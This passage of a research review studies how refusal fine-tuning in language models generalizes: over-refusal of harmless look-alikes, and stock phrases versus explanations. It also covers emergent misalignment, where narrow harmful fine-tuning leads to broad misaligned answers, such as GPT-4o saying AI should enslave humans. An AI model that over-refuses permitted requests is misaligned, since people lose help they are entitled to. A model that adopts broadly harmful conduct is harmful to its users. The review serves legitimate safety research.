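The DataRx method builds on this result by ranking examples by how much more strongly the reference answer signals refusal in the model's internal activity than the model's own answer does. Training on 100 Aegis examples selected this way reduced Llama's harmful answers to 0.7%, compared with 3.4% when the ranking ignored the model's own answer. A dataset can therefore be useful for one model and nearly redundant for another, even though the number and share of refusals are the same.

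### Requests unlike the training refusals

The results so far show under-generalization only in averages. Researchers can measure it directly by leaving one kind of request out of the refusal data and testing the model on it. Bianchi and colleagues did a simple version of this by varying the grammar of the requests. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide…") more often than models trained to refuse instructions. Training on an equal mix of the two worked about as well as training on instructions alone. The harmful topics were the same, so what the models learned depended partly on the form of the request.

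Changing the language of a request alters its form much more. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, wrote harmful requests in 12 European languages and started with two Llama 3.1 models that had largely lost the ability to refuse after other developers modified them. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred response was always a refusal.

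Refusal training in English mostly carried over to new languages. Before training, the smaller model (8 billion parameters) answered 59% of harmful requests in six lower-resource languages, such as Polish and Latvian. After training on 2,889 English pairs alone, it answered 3.3%. The larger model (70 billion parameters) went from 69% to 9.1%, but it still answered 20% of the requests in Slovenian and 14% of those in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages reduced the larger model's average to 0.8%, although it raised the smaller model's to 6.0%. The 12-language set was also 12 times as large, so the larger model's further improvement could come from the extra data as well as the added languages.

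The runs that used only one language each are a better test, and all of them started from the smaller model. After English training, the model answered an average of 2.7% of harmful requests in the other 11 languages. After Latvian training, the average across the other 11 was 22%, and the rate in English was 35%. The model even answered more of the Latvian requests after Latvian training (8.1%) than after English training (6.2%). Refusals in a language the model knows well seem to transfer better. Transfer was also better between some related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

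These results may overestimate transfer in ordinary safety fine-tuning. The starting models had once refused harmful requests, so training may have restored an ability they still partly had. DPO has been less dependable elsewhere. Menezes and colleagues tried it three times on models that had never learned to refuse. In one attempt, the training measure became almost perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The main multilingual results don't include over-refusal, so some of the apparent transfer could come from a general tendency to refuse.

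The evidence on kinds of harm is less direct. *SafeSwitch* (2025) trained a refusal head, a component that makes a model refuse, on one of two safety benchmarks and tested it on types of requests left out of the training. Training on either benchmark made the model safer on those requests. The benchmark with the wider variety of harmful requests helped more, and training on both helped most. The paper suggests variety as the likely reason, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

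In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) studied harms that were rare but present in the training data. Categories that each supplied less than 5% of the training prompts made up 39% of the test prompts. Malware, for example, was 2.1% of the training data. When they trained the models on easy examples before hard ones, and between stages updated the comparison model that DPO uses, harmful answers about malware fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. Across all the outside tests, the average fall compared with standard DPO was 13.6 percentage points, with over-refusal near zero. Both methods used the same dataset, with the same number, share and coverage of refusals, so a model can evidently under-generalize to a rare harm even when the data contain enough examples to prevent it.

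### Number, share or coverage

The number of refusals is the weakest of the three explanations. A model needs some refusals, and a few hundred to about a thousand seem to be enough for the small models in these experiments. Beyond that, the TRIDENT results suggest that more of the same makes little difference. The refusals' share of the data is a better explanation, because it accounts for why adding ordinary data to a fixed set of refusals made Manacá less likely to over-refuse. But adding ordinary data also adds new kinds of harmless request, so coverage could partly explain that result. Share also can't explain why 1% of one dataset helps while 1% of another does harm.

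Coverage fits more of the results if it includes both different kinds of harm and harmless requests that look harmful. It explains why contrast examples reduce over-refusal much more than their share of the data would suggest, and why they help most on similar prompts. The delta rule gives a reason to expect this because an unfamiliar kind of request produces a larger error than one the model already handles correctly.

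The most direct test of coverage gave a mixed result, though. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 TRIDENT examples in several ways, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of them interpretable. Training on examples chosen to cover as many safety-related features per word as possible resulted in harmful answers to 8.9% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for randomly chosen examples. Examples chosen to cover as few features as possible gave 13.2%. If coverage of these features were the main cause of the improvement, this narrow set should have done clearly worse than the random one. The successful method also favoured short prompts with an obvious intent, which may have helped independently.

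Coverage is therefore the best of the three explanations, but also the least precisely defined. A dataset can include every category of harm and still have the same phrase in most of its refusals, as Xue and colleagues' example of the fake testimonial video illustrates. Whether the refusals are broad enough depends on which features of those requests the model learns to use.

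## Which features of a request a refusal attaches to

A harmful request has a harmful part, a topic, some ordinary wording and often the style of the dataset it came from. To find out which of these a model links to refusing, researchers have separated the parts of requests and changed the wording of refusals.

### The harmless part of a harmful request

Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part from the requests in their refusal data and tested whether a trained model refused what was left. One training request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The harmless remainder asked how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. GPT-4o wrote the remainders, and the researchers kept only those it would answer.

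They also had GPT-4o rewrite each remainder at three distances from the original. Level 1 changes the wording but keeps every object and action. Level 2 may drop one detail, and level 3 may drop several. At level 3, the filing cabinet example is just a question about obtaining documents safely from an office.

The main model was a version of Llama-3 8B that another developer had modified to rarely refuse. Xue and colleagues trained it either on refusals alone or on refusals and harmless requests together, with a weight of 0.2 on the refusal loss and 0.8 on the rest. The table shows how often it refused after each kind of training.

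| Harmless test request | Before training | Refusals alone | Refusals and harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Level 1 | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Level 2 | 3% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Level 3 | 2% | 96% | 45% |

After training on refusals alone, the model refused almost everything in the table, so that column reveals little about which features mattered. In the last column, new wording barely changed the refusal rate at level 1, but the rate fell as the rewrites lost details. The model seems to have linked refusal more to the requests' subjects, such as filing cabinets and office documents, than to their exact words. Llama 2, trained with a variant in which each refusal follows a few words of a compliant answer, showed a similar fall, from 67% to 32%.

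### Similarity inside the model

Xue and colleagues then looked for the same link in the model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. They compared requests by the cosine similarity of their last tokens' hidden states, averaged over the layers from the fifteenth onward. Cosine similarity is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For each question in Koala, a set of ordinary user questions, they found the 5 to 20 most similar remainders. The questions the model refused were more similar to their nearest remainders than the questions it answered were to theirs.

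The direction of causation is unclear, though. The test used the Llama 2 model trained on refusals alone, which refused 95% of the remainders. The last token comes just before the response, so its state probably reflects whether the model is about to refuse. A refused question might resemble the remainders for that reason alone.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a measure that depends less on the model's final decision. It estimates the overlap between two requests, meaning how strongly a training step on one changes the model's output for the other. In a simple model that adds up cues, the overlap is the number of cues the requests share. A alone and BC each share one cue with AC, so a step on AC changes the response to both equally, which also gives the delta rule's identity. In a deep network, A and BC can differ in their overlap with AC.

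Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes overlapped heavily before and throughout refusal training, so teaching the model to refuse the harmful requests should also make it refuse the look-alikes. But look-alikes also overlapped with ordinary requests, even more than ordinary requests overlapped with each other, so training the model to help with ordinary requests should also make it help with look-alikes. Which influence is stronger depends partly on the size of the errors, and a model that already helps makes much larger errors on refusals at first. The overlap figures are rough because they are averages over only 25 prompts of each kind.

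The same paper also found a temporary general caution like that suggested by the work on unbalanced classes. When a model was trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals, its probability of refusing to describe how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. That is about twice the share of refusals in the data, although the measure counts some openings, such as "No", that aren't always refusals.

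### Contrast examples that match the refusals

If the model refuses filing-cabinet questions because it has only seen them with refusals, the obvious remedy is to show it harmless ones with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 examples made from the remainders. They compared this with adding about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a standard dataset. The table shows the results for the modified Llama-3 model.

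| Test set | Before training | With 22,000 general instructions | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user questions refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions refused (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Difficult look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
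| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

With the matched examples, the model over-refused less on every harmless set, though still much more than before training. However, it failed to refuse 8.0% of requests in one harmful set instead of 1.4%, and its failure rate rose by two to three points on two others. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the failure rate on SORRY-Bench rose more, from 8% to 25%. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so these figures may miss refusals that were worded differently.

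The maths result is hard to explain by shared wording. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous but are normal in database work. School maths problems contain few such words, yet the model trained with Alpaca refused nearly all the problems. It may have learned to distinguish the two datasets, helping with anything that looked like an Alpaca instruction and refusing anything else. That rule would not fit training data that included the matched examples, which resemble the harmful requests in style and topic.

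A further comparison suggests that the match itself matters. When Xue and colleagues trained on the level 2 or level 3 rewrites instead, the model refused 55% or 60% of the Koala questions, about as many as with Alpaca. Harmful compliance also fell, to about 4%. It is surprising that dropping one detail from each example removed nearly all the benefit, since the same change had lowered refusal of the remainders only from 71% to 64%. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

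Unmatched contrast examples can have very little effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added the 250 harmless XSTest prompts to its 20,000 instructions and 1,000 refusals. On four other sets of look-alikes, the average share of prompts answered rose from 72% to 78% for one model and stayed the same for two others. After training, the models still refused 16% to 26% of the 250 added prompts. The poor match may not be the only reason, because there was only one contrast example for every four refusals, compared with about one for each refusal in Xue and colleagues' experiment.

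The same 250 prompts helped much more when used in a separate stage before refusal training. This stage added 500 harmful requests and trained the model to represent harmful requests and look-alikes differently in a middle layer. The model then answered an average of 88% to 92% of look-alikes, and safety changed little or improved. Contrast examples may therefore work poorly when the model's existing features don't separate the two well.

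López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested matched examples on a larger scale. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. Training on refusals alone raised over-refusal on XSTest, which isn't specific to politics, from 2% to 74%. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless requests that each shared a topic with a harmful one but differed in intent. On 1,539 new pairs, over-refusal fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of the harmful requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The new pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so these results are probably better than they would be on other requests. Refusals outnumbered the matched harmless requests by more than six to one, so harmful requests were not rare in this data.

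Contrast examples can make a model safer. In the *FalseReject* experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 12,000 general reasoning examples, and it then handled only 17% of the harmful requests in AdvBench safely. Adding 1,300 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data raised this to 100%. The answers to these requests described both the safe and the unsafe reading, so they taught the model about danger without refusing. The wording of the responses may therefore matter as much as the choice of requests.

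### Stock phrases and explanations

Kim and Kim tested this by changing the responses but not the requests. A typical refusal in Bianchi and colleagues' data is a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") followed by an explanation of the danger. Kim and Kim made versions with only the phrase, only the explanation, or both. They trained four base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general instructions, then repeated the training with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows how many of the harmless XSTest prompts Llama-3.1-8B answered.

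| Safety examples | Share of training data | Phrase only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 33% | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24% | 71% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 16% | 70% | 35% |

More stock phrases made the model over-refuse much more, but more explanations had almost no effect. The requests and their share of the data were the same in every row, so number, share and coverage can't explain the differences between the columns. Safety was also similar across the three versions. With 256 examples, each complied with 2% to 3% of AdvBench's harmful requests. The explanations did slightly worse on MaliciousInstruct, with 6% compliance compared with 2%, but this difference disappeared with 2,048 examples.

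The other models also answered more look-alikes after training on explanations, but only Llama was nearly unaffected by adding more of this data. When the number of examples rose from 256 to 2,048, Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 points with either kind of response, Gemma-2-9B lost 10 with phrases and 8 with explanations, and Mistral-7B lost 15 with phrases and 7 with explanations.

Error-driven learning suggests a reason for the advantage. Training on any stock refusal makes the same opening words more likely, so the model only has to learn whether to refuse, and any feature that many harmful requests share will help with that. Explanations differ by request, mentioning counterfeiting in one answer and explosives in another, and a model can't predict those words without using the content of the request.

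Several further experiments by Kim and Kim support this:

- **A neutral opening.** They put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation. Llama then answered 44% of the harmless prompts, compared with 71% without it. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained this way thanked the user, warned that pipes could be dangerous and recommended a plumber. A uniform opening can therefore cause over-refusal even if it contains no refusal.
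- **Varied phrases.** Using 15 different refusal phrases, followed by the explanation, raised the share answered from 39% to 55%.
- **Specific explanations.** Explanations that named the requested action led to 80% answered, compared with 66% for ones that mentioned only "such a request".
- **Short explanations.** A single sentence of explanation, about as long as a stock phrase, gave 74%, so the advantage doesn't come from length.

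The judge behind these rates was fairly strict and counted a useful answer with an unnecessary disclaimer as a refusal. The account also doesn't explain why over-refusal hardly increased with more data for the version with both parts, even though that version uses the same stock phrases as the phrase-only version.

Kim and Kim also measured which words affected the model's choice of first token. They removed one token at a time from 79 harmless XSTest prompts and recorded the change in entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is. After training on both parts, the most influential words were alarming ones in 61% of prompts and uninformative ones in another 30%. After training on explanations alone, words that carried the meaning of the request were the most influential in 99% of prompts. This evidence is indirect, since a word can affect the model's uncertainty without determining whether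 it refuses.

### Tying the refusal phrase to one word

In a more direct experiment, Kim and Kim tied the refusal phrase to a single alarming word. They made five versions of the 256 safety examples, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, only the responses to requests containing that version's word began with the phrase. There were about 51 of these, or about 4% of the full training data. The other safety responses had only an explanation. Kim and Kim then tested each model on 50 harmless requests for each word. The table shows the share of these requests that Llama answered.

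| Word in the harmless request | Phrase tied to this word | Phrase tied to another word (average) | No refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 70% | 83% | 80% |
| kill | 76% | 82.5% | 82% |
| money | 36% | 42% | 60% |
| steal | 52% | 65.5% | 64% |
| shoot | 72% | 88.5% | 88% |

Tying the phrase to a word lowered the share of that word's requests that the models answered by an average of 11 percentage points compared with the other versions. The average drop was about 8 points for Qwen, 11 for Gemma and 14.5 for Mistral. With only 50 requests per word, the drop for any one word in one model could be chance. But the share fell in all 20 combinations of word and model, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

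Associations the words had before fine-tuning can't explain the difference, because every version used the same requests and each word was paired with the phrase in turn.

### How the results fit the two models

The delta rule predicts that a model will link refusal to the harmless part of a request when contrast examples are missing, because no helpful answer corrects the link. Matched examples correct it by making the filing cabinet, otherwise a rare cue, appear in both refused and answered requests, so the model has to rely on the theft instead. They also make the model more likely to answer a harmful request about a filing cabinet if it doesn't recognise the harmful part, which could explain the loss of safety. The attention model makes much the same predictions, because it shifts attention away from a topic only after that topic has led to a wrong answer.

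Xue and colleagues' training on refusals alone does give some evidence for the delta rule over the attention model. The starting model already helped with almost everything. The delta rule predicts that training such a model only on refusals will make it refuse requests with ordinary wording, while the attention model predicts that it will still help unless something alarming is present. The trained model refused 96% of the level 3 rewrites, which contain very little of the original requests and nothing alarming. A stricter test would use requests on entirely unrelated topics, because even these rewrites keep some of the original subject.

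Refusing because of an alarming word in a harmless context is the closest match to choosing the rare disease for BC. But the keyword experiment doesn't show that the models behave like people here, because the delta rule and the attention model both link "shoot" to refusing and so predict fewer answers when the phrase is tied to that word. They differ on whether BC produces more refusals than the shared wording alone, and the experiment didn't test that wording by itself.

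There is a hint that it might. After training on 256 stock phrases, Llama refused more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts but solved 56% of GSM8K problems, compared with 57% after training on explanations. It evidently wasn't refusing most of the maths. The delta rule has trouble explaining this difference, because with four general instructions for each refusal it predicts the same 61% chance of helping with A as with BC. But maths problems are a poor substitute for A, because they share little wording with the safety data. The test also showed the model eight solved problems first, which would encourage it to answer.

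In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) came close to presenting BC directly. They took 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time and added an unrelated alarming word to the end of each. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than when they added a neutral word. Despite this large increase, the model still answered more often than it refused, whereas people typically choose the rare disease for BC about 60% of the time.

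The comparison with people is loose. In a scan of more than 71,000 words, the ten added words had moved the model's internal state furthest toward refusal. They were mostly sexual terms and slurs, so a typical alarming word would probably have less effect. In 99% of its refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. The combined prompt may no longer have been harmless, in which case refusing it would be reasonable rather than an error about conflicting cues. Because Qwen3.5-4B is a finished model, nobody outside its developer knows how often each word appeared with a refusal in training.

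Kim and Kim's keyword experiment already controls which words appear with the refusal phrase and swaps them between versions. To become a proper test, it would also need harmless requests that contain only the shared wording, and a distinctive harmless context that appears in training only with helpful answers. Replacing "kill" and "shoot" with invented words would remove any earlier associations.

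## Fine-tuning on nothing but narrow harmful examples

Ordinary requests in refusal data can correct a false link between, for example, filing cabinets and refusing. Most experiments on emergent misalignment have no such examples, because researchers fine-tune a finished chat model on only one kind of harmful answer.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning, but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, when asked for its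 philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

The 20% rate depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, users asked for the insecure code for educational purposes. Neither dataset produced misalignment, so insecure code alone isn't enough to cause it. The amount of data also mattered, since models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

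Betley told Claburn, a reporter for The Register, that every entry in the training data contained vulnerable code. The harmful category therefore has a base rate of 100% in this fine-tuning set and is rare only relative to the model's earlier training data. The set has no examples that show where the behaviour should stop. Both a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful and a model that harms users whenever it can would fit the data perfectly. Betley expected harmless examples to prevent the effect, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) later found that models trained on mixed data can look aligned until the prompt resembles coding.

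In terms of the medical experiment, the model's earlier training as an assistant is a long AB phase, and the fine-tuning is a block of only AC. A is whatever the coding tasks share with other requests, B is the familiar context that most ordinary questions also have, and C is whatever is specific to the coding tasks. After this block, the delta rule gives A a strength of 0.25 for a normal answer and 0.5 for a harmful one. B still favours a normal answer, so A and B together give 0.75 for normal and 0.5 for harmful, compared with 1 and 0 before fine-tuning. The delta rule therefore predicts that most ordinary questions will still get normal answers, but by a smaller margin, and that vague questions with little context are most at risk. The attention model, which protects A, predicts harm only on coding requests. The results for GPT-4o fit the delta rule better.

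### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

Suppose a model trains only on bad medical advice, and each example has two cues, one that occurs only in medical questions and one that occurs in every question. To fit the data, the cues' weights for giving a harmful answer have to add up to 1, and many pairs of weights do.

| Solution | Medical cue | General cue | Harm on medical questions | Harm on other questions | Sum of squared weights |
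|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the weights start at zero, the delta rule always reaches the broad solution, because both cues are present in every example and gain the same amount of weight. This solution also has the smallest sum of squared weights. With nine general cues instead of one, each cue would end at a weight of 0.1, the sum of squares would be 0.1, and the harmful response to other questions would have a strength of 0.9.

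In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated whether something similar is true of real models. To get a narrowly misaligned model for comparison, they had to add a penalty that keeps the model's answers outside the harmful domain close to the ones it gave before fine-tuning. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without becoming generally misaligned.

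Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions on efficiency (how low the training loss gets for a given size of weight change) and stability (how little disturbing the learned weights raises the loss). The general solution did better on both. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise this as the general solution being much easier to reach.

The two-cue example explains the difference in efficiency. The penalty acts like contrast examples by making a harmful response to a non-medical question count as an error. This pushes the general cue's weight toward 0, so the medical cue must supply the full strength of 1. The example explains less about stability, but it suggests that the narrow solution wouldn't last if developers removed the penalty. Cross-entropy errors never quite reach zero, so further training on bad medical advice would again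 increase both weights by equal amounts.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a better solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. None of the 29 schedules listed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* clearly improved broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The experiment used only one model and one dataset, but its results suggest that a developer is unlikely to find the narrow solution by chance.

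A penalty can also reduce task accuracy. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tested this in a related setting, where a model becomes misaligned by training on another model's outputs. The strongest KL penalty reduced misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6%, but task accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points. The weakest reduced accuracy by less than one point but left the misalignment rate at 26.3%. A more targeted penalty, which limited drift along one internal direction, reduced the rate to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. The large accuracy loss may therefore come from penalising every change in the model's answers rather than from keeping the lesson narrow.

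Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of 12 open models during fine-tuning on insecure code and found that the broad lesson usually appeared after the narrow one, although one might expect it to appear first if it is easier. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before broad harm became detectable. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, alignment hardly changed until step 8 of 40 and then got sharply worse.

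The delta rule allows for a delay like this. In the AB-then-AC calculation, the harmful response overtakes the normal one on coding requests once a third of the error is gone, but it takes two thirds for this to happen on the shared wording alone. Both weights for harm grow from the first step, but the broad change takes longer to affect the answer. It is harder to explain why harm appeared in two runs only after the model had fully learned the task, since little error should have been left by then. However, the task score measures only whether the code is insecure, while the loss covers every token and can keep falling. Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually increased as training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss.

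### Distance, task and topic

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that what models learn from narrow harmful examples is less general than it looks. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested each fine-tuned model on 822 prompts from real chatbot users, chosen because a harmful answer was possible. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal state was from its average state for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

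Distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than this figure suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20 before computing the correlation, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though the pattern held across many layers.

Distance could also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. In the three advice datasets, the closest prompts tended to be the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. But distance still predicted harm for insecure code, where it wasn't linked to open-endedness. Li and colleagues also told four of the original models to act evil. The models' answers were then more harmful on average than after fine-tuning on insecure code, but the correlation between distance and harm ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in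 another. If fine-tuning had simply made the models evil in general, it shouldn't have produced the consistent pattern they found.

The format of the training data also affects how much misalignment results. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. For example, they turned a question about blood donation into a function that returns the same wrong answer. Training in the advice format, which is closer to the test questions, produced more misalignment, and changing the format cut the effect by 52.5% on average.

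Soligo and colleagues first found that models trained on different harmful datasets became misaligned along nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. The general solution may therefore be shared across conversations that ask for advice, but not across every kind of harmful data.

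Prompts can be alike in topic or task as well as in format. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the topic of a request from its task. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation) to make 12 harmful datasets of 4,100 examples each. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset and tested it on all 12 combinations.

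Misalignment spread more easily across topics than across tasks. A model trained on harmful tutoring in one subject was usually also misaligned when tutoring in the others, but less so when writing critiques. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling the user directly what to do. As Li and colleagues also suspected, prompts that left more room for a coherent harmful answer produced misaligned answers more often, even within the same task and topic.

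Askin and colleagues also built an artificial language in which they could set the similarity of tasks and topics themselves, rather than having to judge it as in natural language. Each task had two possible answers. In one task, for example, the "aligned" answer was the last item in a sequence and the "misaligned" answer was the first. They trained a small model to give aligned answers everywhere, then retrained it to give misaligned ones for a single combination of topic and task. The misaligned answers spread more to other combinations when the task or topic was more similar to the retrained one, and task similarity mattered more. Neither answer is harmful, so this pattern of transfer doesn't require the model to understand harm.

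The word "narrow" is ambiguous, because a dataset that covers one topic may still represent a very common kind of request. A developer who fine-tunes on harmful medical advice and then tests only other medical tasks could miss the greater risk, which is harmful advice on other subjects.

### Disputes about robustness

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but it was much less reliable in open models. Of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both runs, and three others in one. The two consistent models were among the largest, each with more than 200 billion parameters. The test was fairly strict because it compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to account for the fact that almost any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat.

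Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found misalignment in every model they trained on bad advice, including ones with only about a billion parameters. The kind of data probably explains much of the difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 of their models became misaligned, and broad harm appeared earlier, after an average of 39% of the task. They suggest this is because advice about patients' safety overlaps with their test prompts, many of which concern harm and safety. That explanation fits the results on distance, but it leaves unclear how much of this harm counts as generalisation to a new area.

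Ordinary fine-tuning data aren't always a clean control. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem, about recovery from misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. The first stage produced misalignment, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back.

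The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the near-instant recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. They don't establish why length has such a strong effect. Their result casts doubt on claims of easy recovery but not on the original finding, which they reproduced. It comes from one model and mainly one dataset. Askin and colleagues report that aligned examples from almost any combination of topic and task bring misalignment close to zero, but that result would be more convincing with a check on answer length.

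### Harmful examples with unequal influence

Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. To estimate each example's influence, they compared the gradient it produces with the gradient that would make misaligned answers more likely. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, with 12 runs for each condition.

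| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

All of these examples are bad advice, and even the least influential ones cause misalignment if a model trains on them alone. But adding them to the more influential examples seems to dilute the effect. The differences were larger in very small datasets. Training on one selected 5% of the data, about 295 examples, gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size gave 20%. Even training on a random 5% was about as harmful as training on the full set. The earlier finding that 500 insecure-code examples had little effect therefore doesn't establish a safe number for other kinds of data.

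It isn't clear what makes an example influential. Overconfident or plainly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but choosing examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by estimated influence. The ranking of examples by influence also depended on the model. For car advice, the correlation between different models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Between training runs of the same model, it was 0.75 to 0.85.

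Reading the data therefore gives only a rough idea of the outcome. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which failures would follow from fine-tuning on a dataset. The dataset mattered more than the model being trained. On a balanced test where guessing would score 50%, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% when simply asked for a prediction. A system that first rated how strongly and broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, then combined those ratings with past failure rates, scored 69.7%. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over fully to open conversation.

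### What error adds to similarity

In the delta rule, similarity is already part of how learning works. For small steps, one pass through the training data changes the response to a new prompt *x* by

step × Σ errorᵢ × (xᵢ · x),

where xᵢ lists the cues in training example i, and xᵢ · x is its overlap with the new prompt. If all the errors are equal, the sum depends only on how much *x* overlaps with the average training example, which is close to what Li and colleagues measured. The delta rule therefore predicts their main result. Error adds something to similarity only when it differs between examples or models, or changes during training.

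The control with educational requests is one case where error probably matters. When the user asks for insecure code, the model already gives such code a higher probability, so the same answer produces a smaller error. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a similar idea as a defence. During training, developers add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and the model then shows less of it once the instruction is removed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a fall in emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

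This resembles blocking, because the instruction already predicts the harmful answer and the other cues gain little. But the instruction also makes the training prompts less like the test questions, which could explain the result instead. Testing an equally unusual instruction that didn't ask for the trait would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would reduce the similarity without making the harmful answer more expected.

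Some differences between models also fit error-driven learning. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned tended to worsen more (r = −0.60). A harmful answer is less probable in such a model, so it should produce a larger error. In Askin and colleagues' artificial language, misalignment also spread further from tasks where the model had learned the aligned answer well, though there were only six tasks. However, a better-aligned model also has more room to get worse, and Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the correlation might reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

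The results for individual examples fit less well. If larger errors taught more harm, the examples with the highest loss should have the most influence, but Paulo and colleagues found that loss was a poor predictor of influence. One of their two methods for estimating influence compared only the directions of the gradients. It worked almost as well as the other, even though it ignored the gradients' lengths, which carry much of the information about the size of the error. The direction in which an example pushes the model seems to matter more than how hard it pushes.

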